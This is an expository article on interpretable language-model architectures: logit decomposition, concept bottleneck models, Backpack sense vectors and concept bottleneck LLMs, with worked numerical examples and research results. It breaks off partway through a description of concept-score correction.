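# Concept bottleneck and decomposed architectures for large language models

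## How a language model predicts, and what it means to decompose a prediction

Concept bottleneck and decomposed architectures are language model designs in which predictions pass through parts that a person can read and change. In some designs the parts are named concepts, such as sports or politics. In others they are a few fixed vectors for each word, or entries in a learned codebook. The main alternative is to train an ordinary model first and decompose it afterwards. Both approaches rely on the same arithmetic in the last step of a prediction.

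### From text to probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In their example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one word according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are about one token each, but the German word *Energieinhalt* takes three.

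Most large language models are transformers, which pass a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. *Transformers*, a chapter in an earlier draft of the same textbook, gives 12 layers for the smallest version of GPT-3 and 96 for the largest. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the vector at each position. The hidden state is the vector the model has computed at a position before it predicts a token there.

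The output head turns the final hidden state into scores. It is a matrix $W$ with one row per vocabulary token, and the score of token $y$, its logit, is the dot product of the hidden state $h$ with that token's row:

$$\ell_y = h \cdot W_y$$

The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities sum to one. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against each other token by $e$, about 2.7.

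Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. If the text continues "all the", and the model gave "all" 0.44 and then "the" 0.77, the losses are 0.82 and 0.26, the average is 0.54, and the perplexity is about 1.7. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 50 tokens would have a perplexity of 50. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the textbook, cautions that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it is best compared only between models with the same tokenizer.

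### Why a hidden state is hard to read

A hidden state has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that there is no reason to expect each number to stand for something, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weight matrices to match, and get a model with different numbers but identical behaviour. The hidden state is the running sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers added. The signals in this sum have to overlap, because by the paper's count, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons have contributed to the sum as it has dimensions.

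Changing a hidden state is harder than reading it. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the prefix "The CEO believes that", after which a model may favour "he" over "she". Replacing "CEO" with "nurse" flips the preference, so the bias seems to come from the word. Ideally, one change to "CEO" would remove the bias in every sentence. But in a transformer, changing that word's vector affects all the later layers, altering which positions the attention heads draw on and what the feed-forward networks compute from the result. The paper describes these as "complex, non-linear effects that depend on context". To avoid them, Hewitt and colleagues designed the Backpack, a model with several fixed vectors per word.

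### A prediction as a sum

At the output head the non-linear processing is over, and things get much simpler. Take the prefix "The professor said that", a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers (all values here are invented). The rows of the output head are (1, 1) for "he", (1, −1) for "she" and (1, 0) for "the". Suppose that the hidden state is the sum of three vectors:

- a clause vector, (1.0, 0.0), present because a new clause is starting
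- a professor vector, (0.2, 0.8), from the word "professor"
- a remainder, (0.3, −0.2), from everything else

The total is (1.5, 0.6). Each vector's contribution to a logit is its own dot product with the token's row.

| | "he" | "she" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause vector | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Professor vector | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Remainder | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Logit** | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
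| Probability | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| **Logit without professor vector** | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Probability without professor vector | 27% | 40% | 33% |

The columns add up exactly because the output head is linear, so $(a+b+c)\cdot W_y = a\cdot W_y + b\cdot W_y + c\cdot W_y$. Deleting the professor vector therefore lowers the logit of "he" by exactly 1.0, whatever the other two vectors are.

The effect of deleting a vector on a word's probability depends on the other vectors. Suppose the same professor vector appears in "My brother the professor said that", where the other vectors sum to (1.3, 3.0) and already favour "he" strongly. Deleting it still lowers the logit of "he" by 1.0, but the probability only drops from 98% to 95%. The odds of "he" against "she" fall by the same factor in both sentences, about five.

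There is one complication. Most transformers rescale the final hidden state just before the output head. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, write out the sum with this step included. For two tokens $y$ and $y'$,

$$\ell_y - \ell_{y'} = \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_i w \cdot v_i$$

where the $v_i$ are the starting vector and the outputs of all the heads and feed-forward networks, $w$ is the difference between the two tokens' rows (after a fixed adjustment), and $\rho$ is the root mean square of the hidden state. The sum is still exact, but every part shares the divisor $\rho$, and $\rho$ changes when any part changes. In the example above it would be 1.14 with the professor vector and 0.93 without it. The clause vector's contribution to "he" would then rise from 0.88 to 1.08 although nobody had touched it. So the decomposition is an exact account of one prediction, and a forecast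 of what an edit will do only once the divisor is worked out again.

### What an exact sum leaves open

Gao and Gao tested their formula on transformers of three to four billion parameters. They gave the models a dozen example sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", then asked for the label of a new sentence. In the two models for which they report the check, the summed contributions matched the model's actual margin between the labels with an average error of under 0.05 nats (a nat is one unit of logit). No single attention head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly. When they changed the prompt so that the other label became correct, it took 46 of Qwen3-4B's more than one thousand heads to account for 80% of the direct change in the answer.

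A direct contribution can also give credit to the wrong part. In the same model, the heads that look up the right label are in layers 21 to 29, which together accounted for only about a quarter of the direct change. But in a similar task with six examples, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty of those heads with their outputs from a run with the opposite answer, and this reproduced about 60% of the change. Most of the heads' influence passes through later layers and is counted as those layers' direct contribution. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), on translating transformers into short programs, says that projecting a part's output straight onto the vocabulary produces an "illusory" interpretation if the part acts mainly through other parts.

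The hidden state can be split into parts in many ways. Gao and Gao split it by network component. The method in *DePass* (2025) can instead split it by input token, with one vector for each token in the prompt, and those contributions sum to the same logit. Because the output head is linear, this is true of any set of parts that adds up to the hidden state. The sum would still be exact if we added a random vector to one part and subtracted it from another, so exactness is not evidence that the parts mean anything.

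The designs that use named concepts try to supply the meaning. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define a concept as a pair: a variable that the model computes with, and a description that tells a person what the variable stands for. They then write the logit as

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$, unrelated to the divisor above, is the contribution of the residual, the part of the hidden state that the concepts fail to capture. A model could satisfy this equation with concepts that contribute almost nothing and a residual that does all the work, so it matters how large the residual is.

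### The original concept bottleneck model

The idea of forcing a prediction through named concepts comes from image recognition. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it for modern neural networks. In their model, a network $g$ maps an input $x$ to a list of concept values, and a second, smaller network $f$ maps those values to the label $y$. The prediction is $f(g(x))$, so it depends on the input only through the concepts. One of their tasks was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

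Training needs examples with both the label and the true concept values $c$, and uses two losses. The task loss $L_Y$ measures error on the label and the concept loss $L_C$ measures error on the concepts. In what Koh and colleagues call joint training, the model minimises

$$L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. They also tried training $f$ on the true concept values, separately from $g$ (independent training), and training $g$ first and then $f$ on its outputs (sequential training).

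The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, where the joint model's typical error was 0.418 on a grade from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On bird photographs, the bottleneck models made more mistakes than the standard network. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of the photographs and the independently trained one 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

The main attraction was correction at test time. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that one value, and $f$ recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true values. Correcting just two of the ten cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. (The simulated expert was optimistic, since it made no mistakes relative to the recorded labels.)

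Correction did not always help. With $\lambda$ set to 0.01 on the x-ray task, putting in the true concept values made the grades slightly worse. The variables had drifted away from the concepts they were named after, and $f$ had learned to use the drifted values. So a person can't always safely set a variable by hand, even when it is named after a concept and the output depends on it. The follow-up *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) also acknowledges that its results depend heavily on the choice of $\lambda$.

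Ten concepts may be enough to grade a knee because radiologists use those concepts to assign the grade, but no such list exists for predicting the next word of arbitrary text. Koh and colleagues considered adding a side channel, a direct path from input to output for whatever the concepts miss, but noted that it may also carry information about the concept a person is trying to edit. Madsen and colleagues describe a variant from generative modelling that keeps known concepts, trained on human labels, and adds unknown concepts, which are learned without labels and capture the remaining information. The unknown concepts then have to be kept from duplicating the known ones.

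### Built-in and post-hoc structure

Training builds a concept bottleneck into a model. Researchers recover post-hoc structure from a model that is already trained, for example with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from hidden states. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the two by causal role. It defines a method as intrinsic (built-in) if its interpretable parts lie on the path of computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. This criterion alone seems too broad, because every attention head in an ordinary transformer meets it. In a built-in design, training is also meant to make the parts understandable to people.

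The case against post-hoc methods is that they can find things the model does not use. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe can show that information is present in a hidden state even if the model ignores it. Koh and colleagues also found that probes on their standard networks recovered the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models predicted them, with an average error of 0.68 against 0.53 on x-rays. The probes were linear, which weakens this evidence, because a network may hold a concept in a form that a linear probe misses. Gao and Gao's transplants between runs are also post-hoc, and they do establish what the heads cause. The survey criticizes causal methods of this kind because their findings are too fine-grained to combine into an account of the whole model. Post-hoc methods have the great practical advantage of needing no retraining.

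Researchers disagree about the value of built-in structure, starting with how large its drawbacks are. Gao, Meng and colleagues describe an "alignment tax", because a model restricted to human-readable variables may lose expressive power or need extra labels. Madsen and colleagues report a small penalty that stays constant with scale.

The meaning and stability of the parts are also in dispute. In an example of leakage from Madsen and colleagues, a variable named "sports" might also encode gender, and its contribution would be calculated in the same way. They also cite evidence that sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a finished model's hidden states as sums of a few learned features, find different features when trained from different random starting points. They argue that fixing the concept list before training avoids this problem, but two training runs could still attach different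 content to the same name.

The last dispute is over whether editing the parts can steer what a model writes or remove a bias without damaging something else, and whether seeing the parts helps an auditor catch problems that would otherwise go unnoticed. Koh and colleagues could measure the benefit of a correction against a known grade, but open-ended text seldom has a known answer to compare against.

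## The case for several fixed vectors per word: Backpack models

No one has a list of concepts long enough to predict arbitrary text, so the Backpack model of Hewitt and colleagues does without one. The model learns its parts in training, without labels, and the architecture restricts only what a part can do. Each part is a fixed vector that the model multiplies by a non-negative weight and adds to the input of the output head. Editing one of these vectors therefore pushes the logits in the same direction in every sentence, and only the strength of the push depends on the context. The name presents a backpack as a more orderly kind of bag, in reference to "bag of words", an old term for models that ignore word order.

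### From words to logits

The model first looks up a vector for each token. It uses the same matrix $W$ for this as for the output head, so token $x$ enters as the row $W_x$. A feed-forward network then expands this row into $k$ sense vectors:

$$\big(C(x)_1,\dots,C(x)_k\big)=\mathrm{FF}(W_x)$$

This step doesn't use the rest of the sentence, so a word has the same sense vectors wherever it occurs. The largest model in the 2023 paper has 16 senses for each of 50,257 tokens, or about 800,000 sense vectors of 768 numbers each. Learning every vector separately would take more than 600 million parameters. The model instead computes them with a shared network, which has about 46 million of the model's 170 million parameters.

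Meanwhile, an ordinary transformer processes the text and produces a hidden state $h_i$ at every position $i$. One more attention layer, with a head for each sense, turns the hidden states into contextualization weights:

$$\alpha_{sij}=\frac{\exp(Q_s h_i\cdot K_s h_j)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(Q_s h_i\cdot K_s h_m)}$$

Here $Q_s$ and $K_s$ are learned matrices, and $\alpha_{sij}$ is the weight of sense $s$ of the token at position $j$ in the prediction at position $i$. The formula is a softmax over positions, so for each sense the weights are positive and sum to one.

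The model then adds up the weighted sense vectors of all the tokens so far, and the output head converts the total into logits:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\sum_{s=1}^{k}\alpha_{sij}\,C(x_j)_s \qquad\qquad \ell_y=o_i\cdot W_y=\sum_{j\le i}\sum_{s=1}^{k}\alpha_{sij}\,\big(C(x_j)_s\cdot W_y\big)$$

The last bracket is a single number for each combination of word, sense and predicted token. These numbers are the same in every text, and one could in principle print the whole table. The transformer's hidden states are used only to compute the weights, so context can affect a prediction only by changing how much each entry counts.

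A Backpack also omits the rescaling that an ordinary transformer applies before the output head, which makes all the contributions share a divisor. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, checked the released model and found that the contributions matched its logits to within rounding error. Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, found their Backpacks harder to keep stable during training than transformers, because without the rescaling a batch of poor-quality text could change the sense vectors drastically.

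This small example uses two words, two senses and invented numbers. Sense 1 scores tokens that often come right after the word, and sense 2 scores related tokens. The possible next words are "bar" and "carton".

| Sense vector | Score for "bar" | Score for "carton" | Weight after "milk chocolate" | Weight after "chocolate milk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "milk", sense 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "milk", sense 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
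| "chocolate", sense 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "chocolate", sense 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After "milk chocolate", the logit of "bar" is 0.9 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.2 and that of "carton" is 0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, which gives "bar" a probability of 92%. After "chocolate milk", the two logits swap. The scores are the same in both cases, so the model distinguishes the sweet from the drink only through the weights.

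Suppose someone lowers the score of "bar" under sense 1 of "chocolate" from 3 to 1. The logit of "bar" falls by twice the sense's weight, which is 1.8 after "milk chocolate" and 0.2 after "chocolate milk". The edit never raises this logit in any text. For a given text, it also leaves the weights unchanged, because the transformer computes them from $W_x$ without using the sense vectors. If the edit leads the model to write a different word, the weights at later positions do change. Hewitt and colleagues use such edits to steer topics, reduce gender bias and change facts. A follow-up by Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024), corrects a behaviour by retraining only about ten sense vectors.

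### Two older designs as special cases

Word2vec is a 2013 method for learning word vectors. One version of it, the continuous bag of words, predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the $n$ words around it:

$$p(y)=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(U\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_{x_j}\Big)_y$$

where $v_x$ is the vector of word $x$ and $U$ is an output matrix. This is a Backpack with one sense per word and every weight fixed at $1/n$. Equal weights make word order irrelevant. In the example above they would give "bar" and "carton" a logit of 2 each, whichever way round the two words came. Word2vec's vectors are known for capturing relations between words, and Hewitt and colleagues took the kinship as a hint that sense vectors might do the same.

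A single layer of self-attention also fits the pattern. Head $s$ multiplies the vector $x_j$ of each earlier token by a fixed matrix $OV^{(s)}$ and adds up the results with softmax weights. The product $OV^{(s)}x_j$ depends only on the token, so it is a sense vector. Ordinary transformers break the pattern because their feed-forward layers apply non-linear functions to vectors that already mix several words. A Backpack has these layers too, but uses them only to compute the weights.

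### What the senses encode

One can see what a sense vector does by multiplying it by the output matrix and listing the highest-scoring tokens. Hewitt and colleagues did this and found that the same sense number tended to have the same function for many different words. They wrote the labels below after looking at the lists.

| Sense | Label | Some high-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Next word piece | "pizza": cutter, maker; "interest": rate, groups |
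| 7 | Proper-noun associations | "Apple": macOS, iCloud, Siri; "Messi": Argentina, Barcelona |
| 12 | Relatedness | "tasty": culinary, delicious; "believe": belief, believing |
| 14 | Verb objects and noun modifiers | "build": bridges, wall, rapport; "appreciate": nuance, beauty |

No term in the training loss requires the senses to differ within a word or to be consistent across words. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the consistency comes from the shared feed-forward network. The senses of one word differ because a sense that merely combined the others would be wasted, and models with fewer senses predict worse.

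The labels describe the senses only loosely. "Science" has few proper-noun associations, and its sense 7 favours "replication", "citation" and "Hubble". Its other senses favour "fiction", "religion", "settled" (as in settled science) and "experiments". None of these is a dictionary meaning of "science", and Hewitt and colleagues say that sense vectors are not word senses in the traditional meaning of the term. In a Backpack that Skianis and colleagues trained, the two senses most specific to "rock" both mixed the word's two obvious meanings, with one scoring "shale" alongside "punk" and the other "bedrock" alongside "Stones".

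Lists of top tokens also miss the effects a sense has by lowering scores. In *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, a Stanford student project that Hewitt mentored, Chen and Kim examined the lowest-scoring tokens for function words and found many grammatical patterns. Sense 5 of "the" strongly lowers the scores of plural verb forms such as "were", "have" and "remain", and sense 9 of "and" lowers those of past-tense verbs. For content words such as "sports", the scores across the vocabulary form a bell curve, whereas several senses of "the" and "and" have lopsided or multi-peaked distributions, with words of one grammatical class bunched together.

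### Tests against human judgements of similarity

It is easy to read too much into word lists, so Hewitt and colleagues also ran standard tests of lexical similarity. Each test uses pairs of words that people have rated for similarity or relatedness. A method rates the same pairs, usually by the cosine of the angle between the two words' vectors, and its score is the Spearman correlation between its ranking of the pairs and the human ranking (1 is perfect agreement). SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 (verbs only) test similarity, and RG-65 and WordSim-353 test relatedness.

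A Backpack lets one compare two words by the cosine similarity of a single sense or by the lowest cosine across all 16 senses. The lowest cosine is high only if the words are similar in every sense.

| | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.442 | 0.367 | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| Transformer, 124M parameters | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| GPT-J, 6B parameters | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
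| Backpack, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
| Backpack, lowest of all senses | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |
| Best specialised method, one vector per word | 0.554 | 0.473 | 0.835 | 0.764 |
| Best specialised method, several vectors | 0.605 | 0.528 | – | 0.807 |

Sense 12 outperforms the embeddings of GPT-J, a model 35 times larger, on three of the four tests and falls just short on RG-65. Sense 14, the "verb objects" sense, is the best Backpack measure for verbs and outperforms the specialised single-vector method. Both results fit the senses' labels. Skianis and colleagues reran the tests on the released model and found the same pattern, with somewhat higher scores (for example, 0.568 instead of 0.540 for the lowest-sense measure on SimLex-999). They attribute the difference to vocabulary coverage and to picking the best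 sense for each test.

The comparison with GPT-J uses only the vectors in GPT-J's vocabulary matrix, but a transformer works out most of a word's meaning in later layers. The result therefore shows that sense vectors are good fixed descriptions of words, but not that a small Backpack represents meaning better than a large transformer. Most senses also don't match human judgements closely. In the Backpacks that Skianis and colleagues trained, 6 of 16 senses correlated above 0.6 with WordSim-353, and with 64 senses the number rose only to 8.

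An ordinary transformer's attention heads can be written as sense vectors, but these are evidently less useful than the ones a model learns when trained as a Backpack. Skianis and colleagues tested the 112 heads of a small transformer as sense vectors. The best head scored 0.475 on WordSim-353, compared with 0.731 for the best sense in a Backpack variant of the same size. The heads' fixed vectors also reconstructed the transformer's output poorly, with a relative error of 0.85.

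### Can a sum express negation?

Hewitt and colleagues say they have often heard the concern that adding vectors together is too simple an operation to handle something like negation. In "The soup was not hot, it was", the word "hot" supplies exactly the same vectors as it would without the "not". They reply that the transformer can detect the negation and weight the vectors accordingly, provided that the words in the prefix supply the vectors it needs. For example, if one of the vectors for "hot" gives "cold" a high score, the transformer can put more weight on that vector.

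"Backpack Language Models" leaves open whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers ("We don't know"). It adds that a text with at least as many linearly independent sense vectors as the vectors have dimensions would in principle give the transformer a complete basis to work with. With 768 dimensions and 16 senses per word, this takes at least 48 different tokens, so the argument does not apply to short prefixes. Even a complete basis reaches every possible output only if the weights are unrestricted, and a Backpack restricts its weights.

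Skianis and colleagues work out what the restriction on the weights rules out. Take two words with one sense each, and let their vectors $u$ and $v$ have length one and be at right angles. The model can only output $\alpha u+(1-\alpha)v$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, a point on the line between them. If the correct output is $1.5u-0.5v$, which one might read as "$u$ and definitely not $v$", the squared error is

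$$(1.5-\alpha)^2+(-0.5-(1-\alpha))^2=2(1.5-\alpha)^2$$

This is smallest at $\alpha=1$, where it is still 0.5. No amount of training can remove it.

Two senses per word are enough to solve this problem. If every word has one sense vector that is 1.5 times its target direction and another that is −0.5 times it, the model can put all of the first sense's weight on the first word and all of the second sense's weight on the second word, and the sum is exactly right. No weight has to be negative because the minus sign is in the vector, as it is when sense 5 of "the" lowers the scores of plural verbs. Skianis and colleagues trained small Backpacks on this task with six words. The error was 0.275 with one sense, the same with two, 0.092 with four and 0.002 with sixteen, so training did not find the exact solution that exists with two senses. The one-sense error is below 0.5 because the trained model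 has some error on single words in exchange.

So with the 16 senses that Hewitt and colleagues use, the restriction has almost no effect on this toy task, but it still has some effect on real text. Skianis and colleagues built a differential Backpack, in which each weight is the difference of two softmax outputs and can be negative, and it predicted text better than the original even with 64 senses. In their example, moving "bank" from a river context to a financial one changes the weight on its river sense from −0.10 to −0.50, compared with a change from 0.07 to 0.06 in the original design. This example is not typical. When they switched off the subtraction in a trained model, predictions worsened most after punctuation, word fragments and other tokens without a dictionary entry. They worsened slightly less after words with many meanings than after words with one.

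Allowing negative weights also makes the effect of an edit less predictable. The contributions still add up exactly, but Skianis and colleagues report that every sense takes both positive and negative weights depending on context. An edit that makes a word less likely in one sentence can therefore make it more likely in another. This is a reason to keep the original restriction to non-negative weights when a single edit has to work in the same direction everywhere.

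Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, converted a trained transformer of 360 million parameters into a Backpack by several methods, and its perplexity rose from 25 to between 196 and 357. They argue that a sum of sense vectors is not expressive enough, because 32 directions, one per sense, capture only 85% of the variation in the model's final hidden states. This explanation is weaker than the result, since a Backpack draws on different sense vectors in every text and is not confined to 32 directions overall, as Cruz and Aji partly acknowledge. Backpacks trained from scratch predict about as well as a transformer the size of their weighting network, so the problem seems to be forcing a trained model's hidden states into a form they were not trained to take.

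Cruz and Aji keep the hidden state and add a weighted sum of sense vectors to it, which keeps perplexity at 25. But the hidden state then acts as a very large side channel, and the sense vectors explain only what they add to it.

### What the weights conceal

Hewitt and colleagues answer the question of whether Backpacks are inherently interpretable with "No, but we believe no architecture is." They do claim a mechanical guarantee about how each sense vector acts, but they expect its usefulness to vary with how well the senses happen to specialise for a given purpose.

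The guarantee covers the vectors but not the weights, which still come from a transformer as opaque as any other. Chen and Kim showed how much this matters with pairs of sentences such as "the author laughs and smiles" and "the authors laugh and smile". They compared each word's contributions to "smile" and "smiles" and found the largest difference in "the", which is the same in both sentences. The weight on sense 5 of "the" changes between the sentences because the transformer sets it after processing the subject.

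They then took the weights from each plural sentence and used them in its singular partner. In all 20 pairs of this type the model switched to the plural verb, although the subject was still "author". The reverse swap worked in 13 of 20. In shorter sentences without the second verb, the swaps succeeded only 7 times and once out of 20, so the subject's own sense vectors must carry some of the information as well. (The model also leaned towards plural verbs to begin with, which may explain part of the asymmetry.)

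A person reading the sum would conclude that "the" determined the verb. The arithmetic is correct, but that explanation is misleading, much like crediting a transformer's late layers with what earlier attention heads computed. A bias could also be encoded in the sum's weights, as grammatical number is here, and editing the sense vectors of the obvious word would then not remove it.

### Characters, words and idioms

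Hewitt and colleagues trained only on English, where most common words are single tokens, and wondered whether the design would suit languages in which a token means less on its own. Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026), in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, later used translated sentence pairs to adapt an English Backpack to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish. They checked whether a word's senses are arranged similarly to those of its English translation. The correlation was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.16 to 0.21 after ordinary retraining on the new language. The resemblance is modest, given that the method explicitly trains translations to have similar sense mixtures.

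Chinese is a harder test for a Backpack that treats every character as a token, because most Chinese words have two or more characters. Sun and Hewitt trained such a model with 134 million parameters, and it predicted text about as well as a comparable transformer. Some senses again took on recognisable roles. Sense 10 completes words. For 进 ("enter"), it favours characters that combine with it to form words meaning "settle in", "march" and "attack". Sense 12 mostly captures related meanings. For 天 ("sky" or "day"), it favours "early", "night" and "wake up". The pattern is much weaker for 进, where sense 12 favours "step", followed by "must" and "blanket".

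This leaves open where a whole word's meaning comes from when the model has vectors only for its characters. Sun and Hewitt hypothesized that the characters of a word combine in fixed proportions. For each sense, they measured how the weight on a word was split among its characters, and checked whether the split stayed the same across seven short prompts, such as "The meaning of WORD is" and "I think WORD". They tested 120 compounds, 102 loanwords (which use characters for their sound) and 104 idioms.

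| | Split varies by up to 10% | By 10–20% | By more than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | 84.9% | 13.9% | 1.2% |
| Compounds | 69.5% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Loanwords | 60.6% | 29.6% | 9.8% |

The proportions are fairly stable, most of all for idioms, whose meaning is hardest to work out from the parts. In 大学 ("university", literally "large" and "learn"), the split varied by less than 10% for all 16 senses. Sun and Hewitt cannot explain some exceptions, such as 孤独 ("lonely", from "isolated" and "alone"), where the split varied by more than 20% for nine senses. The prompts are also short and similar. A comparison with neighbouring characters that do not form a word would have helped to show whether the stability is specific to words.

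Averaging the sense vectors of a word's characters gives a rough vector for the word. On two Chinese similarity tests, the best sense of the 134-million-parameter Backpack reached correlations of 0.384 and 0.426, compared with 0.225 and 0.334 for the matching transformer's character embeddings. Word2vec, trained on whole words, reached 0.561 and 0.626, so a plain average of the characters misses a fair amount of word meaning.

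Reading individual senses failed to explain how the model completed idioms. Given the first three characters of 画蛇添足 ("draw a snake and add feet", meaning to spoil something by overdoing it), the model correctly predicted the last, "feet". Sun and Hewitt looked for the sense responsible in models with 16 and 64 senses, but no single sense was enough to produce the character. None of the 16 senses they projected onto the vocabulary gave it an unusually high or low score. The correct prediction appeared only in the weighted sum of the senses.

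## The case for adding named concepts to a trained model: concept bottleneck LLMs

Researchers label a Backpack's senses only after training, by inspecting them. Developers build a concept bottleneck LLM from a trained language model and a list of concepts. They insert a layer with one variable per concept, then retrain the model so that the variables track the concepts and the predictions depend on them. This gives every named variable a meaning chosen in advance, without training a language model from scratch. The method comes from text classification, where a short list of concepts can be enough.

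### Earlier text classifiers

Tan, Bo and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, adapted the design of Koh and colleagues to restaurant and film reviews. A pretrained model such as BERT turns each review into a vector, a linear layer turns the vector into values for concepts such as food and service, and a second linear layer turns those values into a rating. Each concept can be positive, negative or unknown.

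Few reviews come with human concept labels (the film dataset had 100), so Tan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to suggest more concepts, such as "soundtrack", and to label the remaining reviews. Some of its labels were wrong. To compensate, their method, C3M, trains on blends of two examples, using the same weights to average their vectors, concept values and ratings. On restaurant reviews, adding ChatGPT's labels without blending lowered the RoBERTa version's concept accuracy from 96.1% to 91.5%, while adding them with blending gave 96.3%.

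In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) built a text bottleneck model without human concept labels. The model starts with an empty list of concepts. In each of 30 rounds, GPT-4 is given examples that the current model gets wrong and proposes a concept that would tell them apart. For instance, a three-star and a five-star review may both praise the food and the atmosphere, but only the three-star review complains about a limited menu, so "menu variety" would separate them. The program keeps a concept only if it improves the predictions.

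GPT-4 also measures the concepts. Each concept has a question and a set of permitted answers, which the program converts to +1, 0 or −1, and a linear layer computes a weighted sum of these scores. The measurements agreed well with human judgements on restaurant reviews (a median correlation of 0.81) but poorly on fake news (0.32). Ludan and colleagues also inspected the concepts and found that 25% were redundant and another 15% leaked the label, meaning that measuring the concept amounted to doing the classification task. They suggest that a linear layer may also be a poor fit for some tasks, because whether a claim is true can depend on when someone made it, and a weighted sum can't express that.

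The biggest practical problem was cost. A text bottleneck model queries GPT-4 about every concept for every text, even after training, so Ludan and colleagues mostly used just 250 training examples per dataset. *ClinStructor* (2025), a paper on extracting structured data from clinical notes, adds that the repeated rounds of concept discovery are expensive. C3M needs ChatGPT only for training, but it still needs a label for each pair of text and concept, or about 267 million labels for 560,000 texts and 476 concepts.

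### Converting a classifier

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen et al., 2024) presents a much cheaper way to get the labels. Its models, called CB-LLMs, have one version for classification and another for generation. Building the classifier takes five steps.

Sun and colleagues first build a list of concepts by prompting ChatGPT once per class, giving four example concepts and asking for more. For negative Yelp reviews, the examples are "Overpriced", "Unappetizing food", "Unprofessional service" and "broken products". DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries, has 14 classes with 34 concepts each, or 476 in total. The lists for the other three datasets have between 208 and 248 concepts.

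The second step scores every training text on every concept. A sentence embedding model $\mathcal{E}$ converts a piece of text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score of text $x$ on concept $c_j$ is the dot product of their vectors:

$$S_j(x)=\mathcal{E}(c_j)\cdot\mathcal{E}(x)$$

This took 1.7 hours for all of DBpedia, while a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters took 8.8 hours to label just 1,000 DBpedia texts.

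Similarity is only a rough guide to whether a text expresses a concept. A complaint about prices may resemble "Great value for the price" as well as "Overpriced", because all of them are about price. The third step, automatic concept correction, therefore brings in the true class label $y$ of each training text. ChatGPT generated each concept for a particular class, $\mathcal{M}(c_j)$, and the correction keeps a score only if the two classes match:

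$$S^{\mathrm{ACC}}_j(x)=\begin{cases}S_j(x) & \text{if } S_j(x)>0 \text{ and } \mathcal{M}(c_j)=y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

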